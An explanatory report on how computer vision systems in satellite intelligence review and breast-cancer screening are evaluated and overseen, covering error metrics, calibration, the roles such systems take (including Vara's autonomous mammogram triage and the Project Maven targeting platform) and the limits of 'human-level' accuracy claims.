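# Oversight of computer vision systems in intelligence review and medical imaging

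## How computer vision reads an image and how its errors are counted

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images and video. A computer vision system takes an image as input and returns labels, marked locations or scores. Imagery analysts use these systems to search satellite and drone pictures for aircraft, vehicles and weapons, and radiologists use them to search X-rays, mammograms and other scans for disease. Both are readers, people whose job is to examine images and report what is in them.

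Both fields want computer vision mainly because they have so many images to review. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which turns satellite and aerial images into intelligence for military commanders, expects its data to roughly triple over five to ten years, according to NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*. In Norway's breast screening programme, two radiologists read every mammogram and find cancer in about six of every 1,000 examinations, so they spend most of their reading time on examinations where they find none.

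### From image to alert

Military image analysis is mostly classified, but a university team has published a search that shows the steps. In *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites*, Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) scanned about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China containing 16 known missile sites.

A satellite picture is too big for a neural network to process in one piece, so the team cut about 66,000 tiles, each 1,280 pixels on a side at one metre per pixel, into about 19.7 million small overlapping squares, called chips. Because the chips overlap, a site that straddles the edge of one lies whole inside a neighbouring one. Each chip enters the network as a grid of numbers giving the brightness of every pixel. The network then does arithmetic on these numbers in a long series of layers. Early layers detect small patterns such as edges, later ones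 combine these into larger shapes, and the last layer produces a score between 0 and 1 for "missile site".

The team then discarded every chip scoring below 0.9, which left 2,079, roughly one in 9,500. One real site produces detections in several overlapping chips, so the software merged detections within 300 metres of each other and ranked the resulting places by their summed scores. This left an analyst with 354 candidates to check, made up of all 16 known sites and 338 other places. A second pass, with networks for launch pads, missiles and launch vehicles, cut the errors by more than 85% and kept all 16 known sites.

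Other systems draw a box around each object instead of scoring whole chips. The method in *Satellite Imagery Multiscale Rapid Detection with Windowed Networks* (2018) cuts the picture into overlapping squares, 416 pixels on a side, and records each square's position so that the boxes can be placed correctly on the full image. An object in the overlap between squares gets two boxes, so a final step (non-maximum suppression) keeps the higher-scoring box and deletes its near-duplicate. Choosing the size of the squares requires judgement. *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning* (2025) points out that small squares clip large objects, and that objects fill more pixels as a drone descends.

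Software analyses a mammogram in much the same way, but in fewer pieces. The examination usually consists of four X-ray pictures, two of each breast. Transpara, a commercial system from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, searches them for soft-tissue lesions and for calcifications, which are small calcium deposits that sometimes accompany cancer. It scores each suspicious region from 1 to 100, then uses a look-up table to convert the highest score from any view into a score from 1 to 10 for the whole examination (Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*). A competing product, Lunit INSIGHT MMG, colours suspicious areas on a heatmap and also bases the examination score on the highest-scoring view, using a scale of 0 to 100. *Enhancing Early Detection of Contralateral Breast Cancer in Breast Cancer Survivors*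 used Lunit with a threshold of 10, which caught about 90% of cancers in the system's tuning data.

These scores can vary between repeated X-rays of the same object. Alström and colleagues took five X-rays of a plastic breast containing an artificial tumour, all at ordinary clinical settings, and Transpara's region score ranged from 33 to 56. A threshold of 45 would have raised an alert on some of those exposures and not on others. The test used only one tumour in one plastic breast, so it doesn't show how often this variation would matter for patients.

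The radiologist sees the score and the marks on the image, and often has information the software lacks, such as the woman's earlier mammograms, which Lunit's system does not use. In *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues, 2026), two radiologists reviewed examinations that two systems had ranked in their top 5% for risk, although no cancer followed within six years. With earlier mammograms, the radiologists judged 56 of 60 examinations normal. In another 60, without earlier mammograms, they judged only 35 normal, even though they knew that none of the women had cancer.

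### Training, and the different tasks

A network learns what a missile site looks like from images that people have labelled, not from written rules. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers a little at a time so that its scores move towards the labels. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told reporters that labelling means a human identifies the object and passes this on in a form the model can use (Defense One, 2024). NGA planned to spend more than $700 million on labelling.

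Examples of the target are often scarce. Cannaday and colleagues had 101 missile sites outside their search area to train on. As counter-examples, they used the ground five kilometres north, south, east and west of each site, and they enlarged the whole set with rotated and shifted copies. An early version of Transpara was developed with about 180,000 normal and 9,000 abnormal mammograms, according to *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*. Training strengthens whatever feature separates images with the target from those without it, and that feature may be a shortcut rather than the target itself.

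The form of the labels depends on the task. Classification gives one answer for a whole image ("cancer suspected"). Detection finds each object and marks where it is. Segmentation outlines the object pixel by pixel. Change detection compares images of the same place taken at different times, or the detections from those images. In a demonstration by the mapping company Esri, software emailed an analyst when one day's aircraft detections differed sharply from the previous day's. The software also labeled a boat in the bay near San Diego's airport as an aircraft, with a score of 35%.

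Unlike these single-task systems, general models such as GPT-5.5 take both images and text and answer questions about a picture in sentences. According to *MedJev* (2026), this makes their medical answers difficult to evaluate, because an evaluator has to extract the decision from the text by matching words or asking another model, and may count a correct finding as wrong if the wording is unexpected. A sentence also doesn't provide a score on which to set a threshold. Specialised detectors are still much better at marking locations on familiar material. In *LocAnyMed* (2026), one of them scored 66 out of 100 for correctly placed boxes on medical images, against 14 for GPT-5.5. On another set of images, however, the specialised detector's score fell to 1, while GPT-5.5's fell only to 12. Some systems, such as *RemoteAgent* (2026), combine the two approaches. It uses a general model to interpret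 vague requests about satellite images and a dedicated tool for detection, which brought it within a point of the best specialised system.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Counting errors requires a reference standard, which is the set of answers treated as true. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a Danish screening study, counted a case as positive if tissue examination had confirmed cancer, and as negative if the woman stayed free of cancer until her next screening or for up to 24 months.

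The choice of reference standard changes the error count. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) included 15 Swiss women whose cancers were found within a year of a mammogram that radiologists had judged unsuspicious. The system flagged 10 of the 15. If the reference standard had stopped on the day of screening, all 10 correct flags would have been counted as false alarms. Satellite work has the same problem, which is harder to correct there because there is no equivalent of a biopsy. Two of the 16 "known" sites in the Chinese search had been discovered recently by an earlier machine-assisted search, and both would have been counted as errors against an older list of sites.

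Once there is a reference standard, every image falls into one of four cells. Suppose a system examines 1,000 images, 50 of which contain the finding:

| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alert | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

- Prevalence, the share of images with the finding, is 50/1,000, or 5%.
- Sensitivity, the share of real cases that the system finds, is 45/50, or 90%. Computer scientists call it recall.
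- Specificity, the share of clear images that it correctly passes, is 855/950, or 90%.
- Precision, the share of alerts that are correct, is 45/140, or 32%. Doctors call it positive predictive value.

Overall accuracy here is 90% (900 correct answers out of 1,000). A system that never raised an alert would score 95%, which is a good reason to distrust accuracy as a headline figure.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) draws a distinction that helps in reading such tables. Sensitivity and specificity are the shares of images with and without the finding that the system classifies correctly, but a reader looking at a new image doesn't yet know which group it belongs to. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so a reader can use it to judge how likely an alert is to be real. It falls as the finding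 gets rarer, even when sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

Detection also needs a rule for how closely the system's box must match the reference box. Evaluators usually divide the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover, a ratio known as intersection over union, and commonly accept a box at 0.5 or above. The threshold can greatly affect the score. The specialised detector in *LocAnyMed* scored 83 at a threshold of 0.5 and 19 at 0.95. Detection also has no natural count of correct negatives, since an image contains any number of places where a box could have gone and didn't. Detection studies therefore report precision and recall and usually leave out specificity.

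### What the summary curves hide

Every number in the table applies to a single threshold. Lowering the threshold lets the system catch more real cases but also raises more false alarms. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUC or AUROC) is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random scoring gives an area of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

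An area under the curve does not specify a threshold or account for the consequences of each kind of error. The missile-site network had an area of 99.995% in cross-validation, where each round of training leaves out part of the training collection for testing. But its first list from the real search contained more than twenty candidates for every known site.

Some researchers conclude that AUROC misleads when findings are rare, and prefer a curve of precision against recall. Van Calster and colleagues disagree. They argue that AUROC does what it is meant to do, which is measure how well scores separate cases from non-cases, and that precision-recall measures are worse for medicine because they ignore the people whom the system correctly clears. They accept that correct negatives may hardly matter in some non-medical uses. Searching empty terrain seems to be one such use, so it may be reasonable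 to use different curves in intelligence review and medical imaging. With either curve, someone deciding whether to use a system also needs the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives at the actual threshold.

Average precision is the usual summary for object detection. Suppose there are four missile launchers to find, and a detector's boxes, ranked from highest score to lowest, are right, right, wrong and right. Precision at the three correct boxes is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, and the missed launcher counts as 0. The average is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0)/4, or about 0.69. Benchmarks with several kinds of object average this figure across them ("mean average precision"), so good results on trucks can offset poor ones on launchers.

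Adding a hundred wrong boxes, all with lower scores than the last hit, leaves the average precision at 0.69, even though an analyst using a low threshold would have to look at every one of them. *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) illustrates this problem. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) adds that average precision depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't help in choosing a threshold. Detectors with very different faults can also have the same average precision. *One Metric to Measure them All* (2020) shows three sets of detections that do, though their precision-recall curves are quite different.

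A metric's name also needs checking, because it can refer to different formulas. Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, found that a well-known 2018 cell-imaging competition had used the name "mean average precision" for a different formula, which later papers copied. They also warn against using a metric suited to a different task. For example, sensitivity counted over pixels can be high in a cancer patient's follow-up scan even when the system misses a small new tumour.

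### When a score is a probability

A score of 0.9 can be read as a 90% chance only if the system is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of findings with that score are real. Networks are not automatically calibrated. The last layer commonly applies a function called softmax, which converts raw outputs into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that these numbers have the form of probabilities, with no guarantee that they match how often the system is right.

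The standard check sorts cases into bins by score, often ten of them, and compares the average score in each bin with the share that turned out to be real. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |share real − average score|

If 200 of 1,000 findings have scores around 0.9 but only 120 of those 200 are real, that bin has a gap of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and adds 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 to the total. For detectors, the bins hold boxes instead of whole images.

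A model can rank cases correctly and still assign them entirely wrong probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues discuss a risk calculator for ovarian tumours that had an AUROC of 0.91, but their 894 patients had 23% more cancers than it predicted. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, even though women at very high risk would then be given a probability close to zero.

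Mammography scores are often not meant as probabilities. The makers of Transpara set its ten exam scores so that each would cover about a tenth of screening mammograms, so a 10 means that an exam ranks in about the top tenth. Martiniussen and colleagues note that slightly under 90% of examinations in the top 5% of scores are not cancer. The same score can also mean different things on different equipment. In the Swiss data, a threshold of 23 flagged 23.5% of mammograms from one make of machine and 5.0% from another, and Blum and colleagues still found a large difference in scores after adjusting for age and breast density.

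Engineers can often repair calibration by rescaling the scores, but they need labelled images similar to those the system will be used on. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a detector's calibration often fails on new kinds of data. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) reviews studies of medical image-and-text models and finds that the models are consistently overconfident. In *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, six general models classified outlines of cell nuclei from breast tissue with 49.6% accuracy and an average confidence of 67.6. Always giving the more common answer would have been more accurate.

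Calibration has a further gap, because an ordinary object detector scores the boxes it draws but not the rest of the image. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that this leaves no probability of emptiness to check or correct. When an image comes back without boxes, a reviewer can't tell from the output whether it is clear or the system missed something.

### What oversight means

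In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as the deliberate activity of one or more people who monitor a system's operation and output, and intervene when necessary, to reduce the risks of using it for a specific task. "Deliberate" means that an organisation assigns and trains particular people to do it. In their example, which is software that looks for bleeding in head scans, a radiologist corrects errors in individual cases, a senior radiologist audits decisions, a safety officer watches for declining performance, and a compliance officer can demand retraining.

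*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines oversight more narrowly. An overseer stands outside the normal chain of decisions and can step in, whereas someone who must sign off on every decision is part of the chain. Under this definition, a radiologist who reads every mammogram with a score beside it would be doing the task, and somebody else would have to oversee both the radiologist and the system. The definition is useful because under it a hospital or a military headquarters can't cite a signature as proof of control. But the individual reader should still count, since in many arrangements nobody else sees the image in time to correct an error.

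*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists four things, taken from earlier work, that either kind of person needs to be effective: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which an exhausted reader lacks), and the motivation to do the job properly.

In intelligence review and medical imaging, oversight covers control of the system's role, testing before use, review of individual results, monitoring over time, and redress. Redress goes beyond Gaube and colleagues' definition, which measures oversight by the harm it prevents. A patient with a missed tumour, or a family living at a misidentified site, also needs someone to find out what went wrong and answer for it.

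## Deciding what the system may do and what stays with people

An organisation has to decide what a computer vision system will do before it can test it properly. The same mammogram software can sort a radiologist's queue or report examinations as normal without a radiologist looking at them. If it gives a cancer a low score, a radiologist working through the sorted queue will still see the examination, but later. If the software reports on its own, no radiologist sees it, and the cancer is found at the next screening or when the woman notices a lump.

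Five roles cover most uses of computer vision in both fields. In each role, the system does something a person would otherwise do, so that person loses a chance to notice a particular error.

| Role of the system | What a person no longer does | Error that can go unseen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordering the queue | Choose which image to open first | A real case with a low score waits, or nobody reaches it |
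| Marking findings for a reader | Search the image without prompting | A real finding with no mark on it |
| Acting as second reader | Make the second independent judgement | A real case that the remaining reader and the system both miss |
| Drafting the report or target entry | Work out from scratch what the record should contain | A wrong or missing statement in a draft that looks complete |
| Closing a case alone | Look at the image | Any real case that the system passes as clear |

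The order is only a rough guide to risk, because the setting can turn a modest role into a large one.

### What each role takes away

Deciding which images radiologists read first looks like the safest role for the system. NICE's *Artificial intelligence in mammography*, from the body that advises England's health service on treatments and devices, lists this as a possible use, with radiologists starting with the images that have the highest chance of cancer. Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital does something similar with Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's near-term risk of cancer from her mammogram, though radiologists still interpret the images. According to MedImaging's *AI-Guided Mammogram Triage Speeds Same-Day Breast Cancer Workup*, women with high scores get further imaging the same day, and a biopsy if they need one.

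A hospital eventually reads every scan in its queue, so a bad ranking only delays some readings, but satellite companies can produce far more images than analysts can review. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate by the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar that in 2022 one analyst would have needed 85 years to review a single day of the company's images. By that estimate, keeping up with Maxar alone would take about 31,000 analysts, so images near the bottom of the queue never reach a person. Even if an agency describes the software's role as setting priorities, it has therefore let the software close most of its cases.

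Software that marks findings still shows the reader the whole image, but the reader no longer has to search it without guidance. Vara, a Berlin company that makes mammography software, distinguishes older detection aids, which mark a region without judging it, from the diagnosis aids of the past decade, which also rate how suspicious the region is. A recent example for lungs is Median Technologies' eyonis LCS, which finds and characterises nodules on CT scans. The company's figures are 93.3% sensitivity and 92.4% specificity, according to AuntMinnie's *Median gets CE marking for lung cancer screening software*. At that sensitivity, the software misses about one case in 15. The reader can still find a missed case, but only by continuing to search after reviewing the marks.

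A mark can also prompt an action that people would not otherwise have taken. In a 2019 strike at Barisha, Syria, software from Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme, flagged a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in the attack, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk* (2026). When software finds an object first, the person checking the alert has no earlier opinion of their own to compare it with.

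In breast screening, software can also replace one of two readers. The British programme has two people read each mammogram and uses arbitration to settle disagreements. In October 2025, Vara (2025) announced a European certificate for second reading and called its product the only one on the market that could act as an independent second reader for both screening and diagnostic use. According to Medical Device Network, the British company Kheiron had already obtained a CE mark for second-reader software. Medical devices need this mark to be sold in the European Union.

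Whether software can safely replace the second radiologist depends on which cancers it misses, as well as how many. Suppose each of two readers misses 20% of cancers. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same cancer 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). If both tend to miss the same faint cancers, the figure can rise as high as 20%. Software with the same sensitivity as a radiologist can therefore be a better or a worse second reader. Its correct alerts also don't help if the arbitrator dismisses them.

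An intelligence agency could also use software as a second reader by running it over images that an analyst has already cleared. A proposal for a "second look" needs to specify whether the software would add a check in this way or replace one of two analysts, which would remove a human check.

When the system drafts a report, the reader edits and signs it. Grand Challenge's *Vara*, a catalogue entry based on company information from March 2025, describes software that sorts mammograms into "normal", "no classification" and "safety net", and fills in the report for the normal ones. In PRAIM, a large German study of Vara's software, radiologists spent less time on examinations that the system classed as normal than on the others, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-supported mammography is safe and effective in real-world settings*. The hospital may want this, since nearly all of those examinations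 are normal. But a radiologist who only glances at a pre-filled report is almost letting the system close the case, while the hospital's records still show a human reading.

The "safety net" appears only when the reader has judged an examination normal or benign but the software rates it as highly suspicious. It doesn't take over any human task, although a reader who relies on it may search less carefully.

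The same catalogue entry is a good reason to read a product's certificate rather than its marketing. In March 2025 it listed "AI-only diagnosis" as a suggested use, a year and a half before Vara held a certificate for closing cases. At the time, the official intended use described the product as software that "aids in assessing" breast images. An overseer should write down which role the organisation has chosen for the system, and for which images, and check that the certificate covers it.

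### Medical systems that close cases

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. It is used in primary care to examine photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, and no clinician interprets the result. Specialists can correct false alarms because they see the patients the system flags, but patients whose disease it misses have no reason to see a specialist.

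In 2022, the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a European certificate for ChestLink, which issues the report for chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality and leaves the rest to radiologists. Its role is narrower than IDx-DR's because a person is still responsible for every positive finding.

In September 2026 Vara received a certificate for the same arrangement in mammography, which it calls autonomous triage. According to Vara (2026), the system may report an examination in organised population screening as normal without a radiologist if it classifies it as clearly normal, but at least one radiologist must read every other examination. The software therefore cannot call a woman back for more tests by itself. According to The Next Web, the certificate does not cover women with symptoms or diagnostic work.

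The certificate allows Vara to offer this use across Europe, but it doesn't oblige any country to adopt it. Vara says any rollout will follow national guidelines and each country's clinical readiness, and it does not expect screening programmes to switch at once. A national programme would have to decide whether software may close cases at all, what share it may close, and how many radiologists should read the rest. MedTech Dive notes that the European standard is two radiologists per mammogram. The certificate requires only one for examinations the system does not close, so a programme could keep two on these harder cases or use one to save reading time there as well.

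Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer, and the system closes 60,000 of the examinations without a radiologist reading them. If those examinations include 2% of the cancers, twelve women with cancer will receive a normal result. Two radiologists would probably also have missed some of the twelve. But unless somebody re-reads a sample of the closed examinations, the programme will learn about these women only when their cancers appear.

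Vara cites PRAIM, a study it funded, as evidence for the certificate. As The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested a different role, because it compared ordinary double reading with double reading in which radiologists had the software's help. The researchers later calculated what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations tagged as normal. Because radiologists had read them, the calculation can count cancers that the software would have passed and a person caught, but it can't show how radiologists perform once the easy examinations are gone. In the invented programme above, cancer would be more than twice as common among the examinations left for them.

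Vara also says its monitoring software, which returns a site to full human reading when performance drifts, provides the continuous human oversight that EU law will require. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as something people do, so Vara's claim is true only if somebody with authority receives the warnings and acts on them.

### How Project Maven grew

The US military had too few trained analysts to watch all the cameras on drones over Iraq and Afghanistan, and some cameras recorded around the clock without anyone reviewing the footage, according to CSIS. In 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team called Project Maven to apply machine learning to the problem and put a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, in charge. Its six founding members were not experts in AI or computer science, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reported, and their first job was to find partners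 among companies, universities and the analysts who watched the video.

Cameron Stanley, a former head of Project Maven who is now the Pentagon's AI chief, has said its original aim was to direct people's attention. Analysts who stared at a screen for 16 hours a day got tired, became distracted and missed things, he said in a demonstration described in DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026). At that stage the software marked objects in video, but its role has widened a good deal since.

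Google, an early partner in Project Maven, withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps then developed a platform, the Maven Smart System, through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes 90-day cycles in which soldiers tried the software, developers changed it, and the next exercise tested the result. In one case, soldiers noticed an algorithm doing worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it.

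The name "Maven" now refers to two things. NGA Maven produces the computer vision models and their detections. The Maven Smart System displays those detections beside other intelligence and supports the decisions that follow. The Pentagon split responsibility for the project in 2022. NGA took the geospatial work, including the vision models, and the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions.

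On 9 March 2026 Steve Feinberg, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered that the platform's "system administration, oversight, support activities, and related responsibilities" move from NGA to the CDAO, according to his memo, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026). The memo also moved the power to authorise the platform's operation from NGA to the department's research and engineering leadership. Feinberg wanted the platform to become a program of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. He wrote that this would create clear lines of accountability.

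It may do so for the platform but not for the vision models. Katrina Manson, a journalist who has written a book on the project, told DefenseScoop that she read the memo as changing nothing for NGA's Maven. If she is right, one organisation is responsible for a wrong label and another for what users do with it, and an investigator would need records from both. The CDAO is also spreading the platform through the department, which gives it a reason to want wide use, so another office might be better placed to restrict the system's role.

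The platform has grown quickly, from more than 20,000 users in May 2025 to more than 100,000 by September 2026, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Defense One, 2026) reports that the platform's uses now include logistics, force readiness and budget data. The Pentagon has disclosed little about the results. When it appointed a new program director in the summer of 2026, sources quoted in *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (DefenseScoop, 2026) complained that it had published hardly anything on the platform's progress as a command system. In November the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office and said the mission was unchanged.

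### From a sensor to a strike

The route from a picture to an attack runs through several human decisions. Put together from CSIS, Probasco and Stanley's demonstration, it looks like this:

1. Satellites, drones, radar and other sources feed data into the platform. US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 sources in 2024.
2. Computer vision models search the images and video and label possible targets.
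3. Each labelled object appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen.
4. A person validates the label or rejects it.
5. A user moves the detection into a targeting workflow with a few clicks. Staff narrow the entries down to lawful targets and put them in order of priority.
6. An algorithm proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons for the strike, using factors such as distance, fuel and time to reach the target.
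7. The chain of command approves or refuses the strike. A user can send the order through the same platform, and analysts then examine the damage on the incoming video.

The system marks findings in the early steps and helps draft the target entry in the later ones. If people watch video only when a yellow box appears, the system also closes the rest without human review. A missile launcher that it fails to box then never reaches step 4, so the later approvals cannot correct the miss.

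The person at step 4 answers a narrow question, such as whether the object in the box is a truck. Step 5 covers whether the truck belongs to an enemy unit and whether the building beside it is a barracks or a clinic. Answering those questions usually takes information that isn't in the picture. Even if the label is correct, out-of-date maps can lead to a disastrous strike. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that a preliminary US military assessment of the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, mentions out-of-date maps. If a headquarters records only that "a human validated the target", the record doesn't show which of these questions the human answered.

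Probasco reports the best-known figure for how much staff the platform saves. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the US targeting cell from the Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 people and is regarded by many as the most efficient in American military history. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched one exercise, so the figure is better supported than a company's advertisement. But the comparison covers speed and staffing, not how often either cell would have picked the wrong building, and the live firing in the exercises was at practice targets.

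Much of the work that disappeared was probably moving data around. Cukor has said that before such systems, staff spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Cutting the time spent gathering data need not weaken oversight, and it removes some errors, since people make mistakes when they copy coordinates between eight or nine separate systems. But some of the people who moved detections from one screen to the next presumably looked at them, so with 20 people there are fewer chances for someone to point out an odd entry.

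The time available for each decision matters as much as the number of people. Army leaders hope that units will make 1,000 decisions an hour, choosing some targets and dismissing others. In a cell of 20 people, each deciding alone, a person would have 72 seconds per target. If two people had to agree on each target, each person would have 36 seconds. That may be enough time to confirm a tank in open desert, but not to find out who lives in a house.

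CSIS says the platform helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, about ten times what was possible before. It also says the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but CSIS provides measurements only for speed. Nilza Amaral of the research institute Chatham House, whom Klare quotes, worries that approval could become a formality as people come to rely on the machine. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that introducing Maven had reduced harm.

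A former senior defense official described two uses of the platform to DefenseScoop. It can supply a picture of the battlefield and a list of possible targets, which staff then take away and review, or staff can do the targeting on the platform itself. The official called a move from the first use to the second "a big deal". The screen would look much the same afterwards, so somebody should have to approve the change explicitly.

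### What language models add

Besides vision models, the platform contains large language models, which work mostly on text and the output of other software. Sean Batir, formerly NGA's chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that language models can identify patterns over time in thousands of detections from vision models. They can also help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An unnamed NGA official credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase, though neither estimate comes with a published test.

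Anthropic's Claude supplied these functions first. Klare describes users generating lists of targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranking them by strategic importance, and producing new lists after the system had reviewed damage reports. This is drafting, but on a larger scale than filling in a form for one vehicle. People no longer decide which targets to consider. An officer who checks every entry can catch a wrong one, but will have trouble noticing what the list leaves out or understanding why one site ranks above another.

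The two kinds of model also need different checks. A person can compare a vision model's label with the pixels in the box. A language model's conclusion, say that a group of trucks is preparing to move a missile unit, may rest on hundreds of detections and several documents, and no single image will confirm it. In an example Palantir published in March 2026, drone detections went into the platform and then to a language-model assistant, which recommended next steps. A wrong detection reaches the assistant as a fact, and the error may be hard to recognise in a fluent paragraph. A reviewer therefore needs to be able to trace a sentence back to the images it is based on.

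The underlying model can also change. In 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic after it refused to permit unrestricted use of Claude, and made agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI and Google to provide their technology on classified networks. Palantir says its software can work with different models. That is convenient for a buyer, but a decision about what a system may do is based on how a particular model behaved, so it should lapse when that model is replaced.

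### Intelligence that no person has checked

NGA has already let software complete some products with no human involvement, according to remarks by Whitworth, then its director, in Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. He announced that the agency was putting a standard border around these products with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Their readers include military commanders, the secretary of defense and the president, and Whitworth wanted them to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions.

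The label includes a matrix showing whether a machine distributed the product, interpreted the image, or both. Software fills in the matrix from information about the product. If a machine only distributed the product, an analyst has still judged the image, and the likely mistakes concern who received the product and when. If a machine interpreted the image, the first person to question the finding may be the commander who reads it, who has less training in imagery than an analyst and probably less time.

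Labelling also works only when there is a report to label. If the software overlooks a launcher, it produces no report. A commander can treat each of ten labelled reports with suitable caution and still not know that an eleventh is missing.

Whitworth wanted people's role to vary with the use. He said a person may need to double-check the model for targeting, warning and the safety of navigation. NGA's pilot scheme for accrediting models similarly has four levels, based on the use and the degree of autonomy. This seems right, because a detector can be good enough for one purpose and not for another. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) gives the example of tanks. An analyst studying a region may only need to know that an object is a tank, but someone planning a strike may have to know whether it is a T-72 or a T-90, two Russian-designed models that look alike from above.

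Pierson, formerly NGA's director for analysis, wrote in January 2026 that machine-made products were still far from the norm and that analysts mostly scanned images, identified objects and assessed changes by hand. Pierson blames habit, unclear rules on accountability and slow purchasing more than the technology, and proposes that software make the first pass over everything by default. Analysts would scan by hand only where they could justify it, but people would still handle interpretation and judgement.

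The case for machine-first detection is strong where nobody would otherwise watch the footage, because an imperfect search finds more than no search. Pierson also cites radiology as a model, saying that machines there perform the first pass while clinicians remain responsible for the diagnosis. The parallel is weaker than it looks, because in most of radiology a doctor still opens every examination, including those without an alert, and so can catch what the software missed. Under Pierson's default, nobody would look at most images without an alert, which makes it much closer to Vara's autonomous triage. Vara needed a separate certificate for that role, limited to a single kind of examination. An intelligence agency that adopts machine-first detection lets its software close cases, so it should require evidence about the images the software dismisses as well as the alerts it raises.

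## Checking a claim of human-level accuracy

The evidence for giving a system one of these roles is often a comparison with people. "Radiologist-level" describes the result of one such test, not a property of the software. Whoever designed the test chose the task, the images, the people, the time and information those people had, and the answers that counted as true. Changing any of these choices can reverse the result, as a famous comparison on ordinary photographs shows.

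### The human error rate on ImageNet

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and between 2010 and 2017 its creators ran a yearly competition on it. A system had to name the main object in each picture from a list of 1,000 categories. It could give five guesses, and the picture counted as an error only if all five were wrong.

*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) is the source of the human error rate of about 5%, which is based on one person's labels. Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, practised on 500 images, labelled 1,500 more at about a minute each, and got 5.1% wrong. A second person practised on 100 images, labelled 258, and got 12.0% wrong. GoogLeNet, the network that won in 2014, got 6.8% wrong on Karpathy's images and 5.8% wrong on the second person's. Its error rate was therefore higher than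 Karpathy's and about half the second person's, but only Karpathy's figure became known as human performance.

The list of categories includes more than 100 breeds of dog, and over a third of Karpathy's 76 errors came from confusing similar categories like these. In about a quarter of them, he hadn't realised that the right category was on the list. Someone who knew dog breeds and had practised more with the list might have set a much lower human error rate.

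In February 2015 a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94% and said it had surpassed human performance. The lead was 0.16 percentage points, but the human error rate was based on 1,500 images, which gives it a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way. By the end of the year another Microsoft network had reached 3.57%, a lead too large for chance to explain, although the comparison was still with one student.

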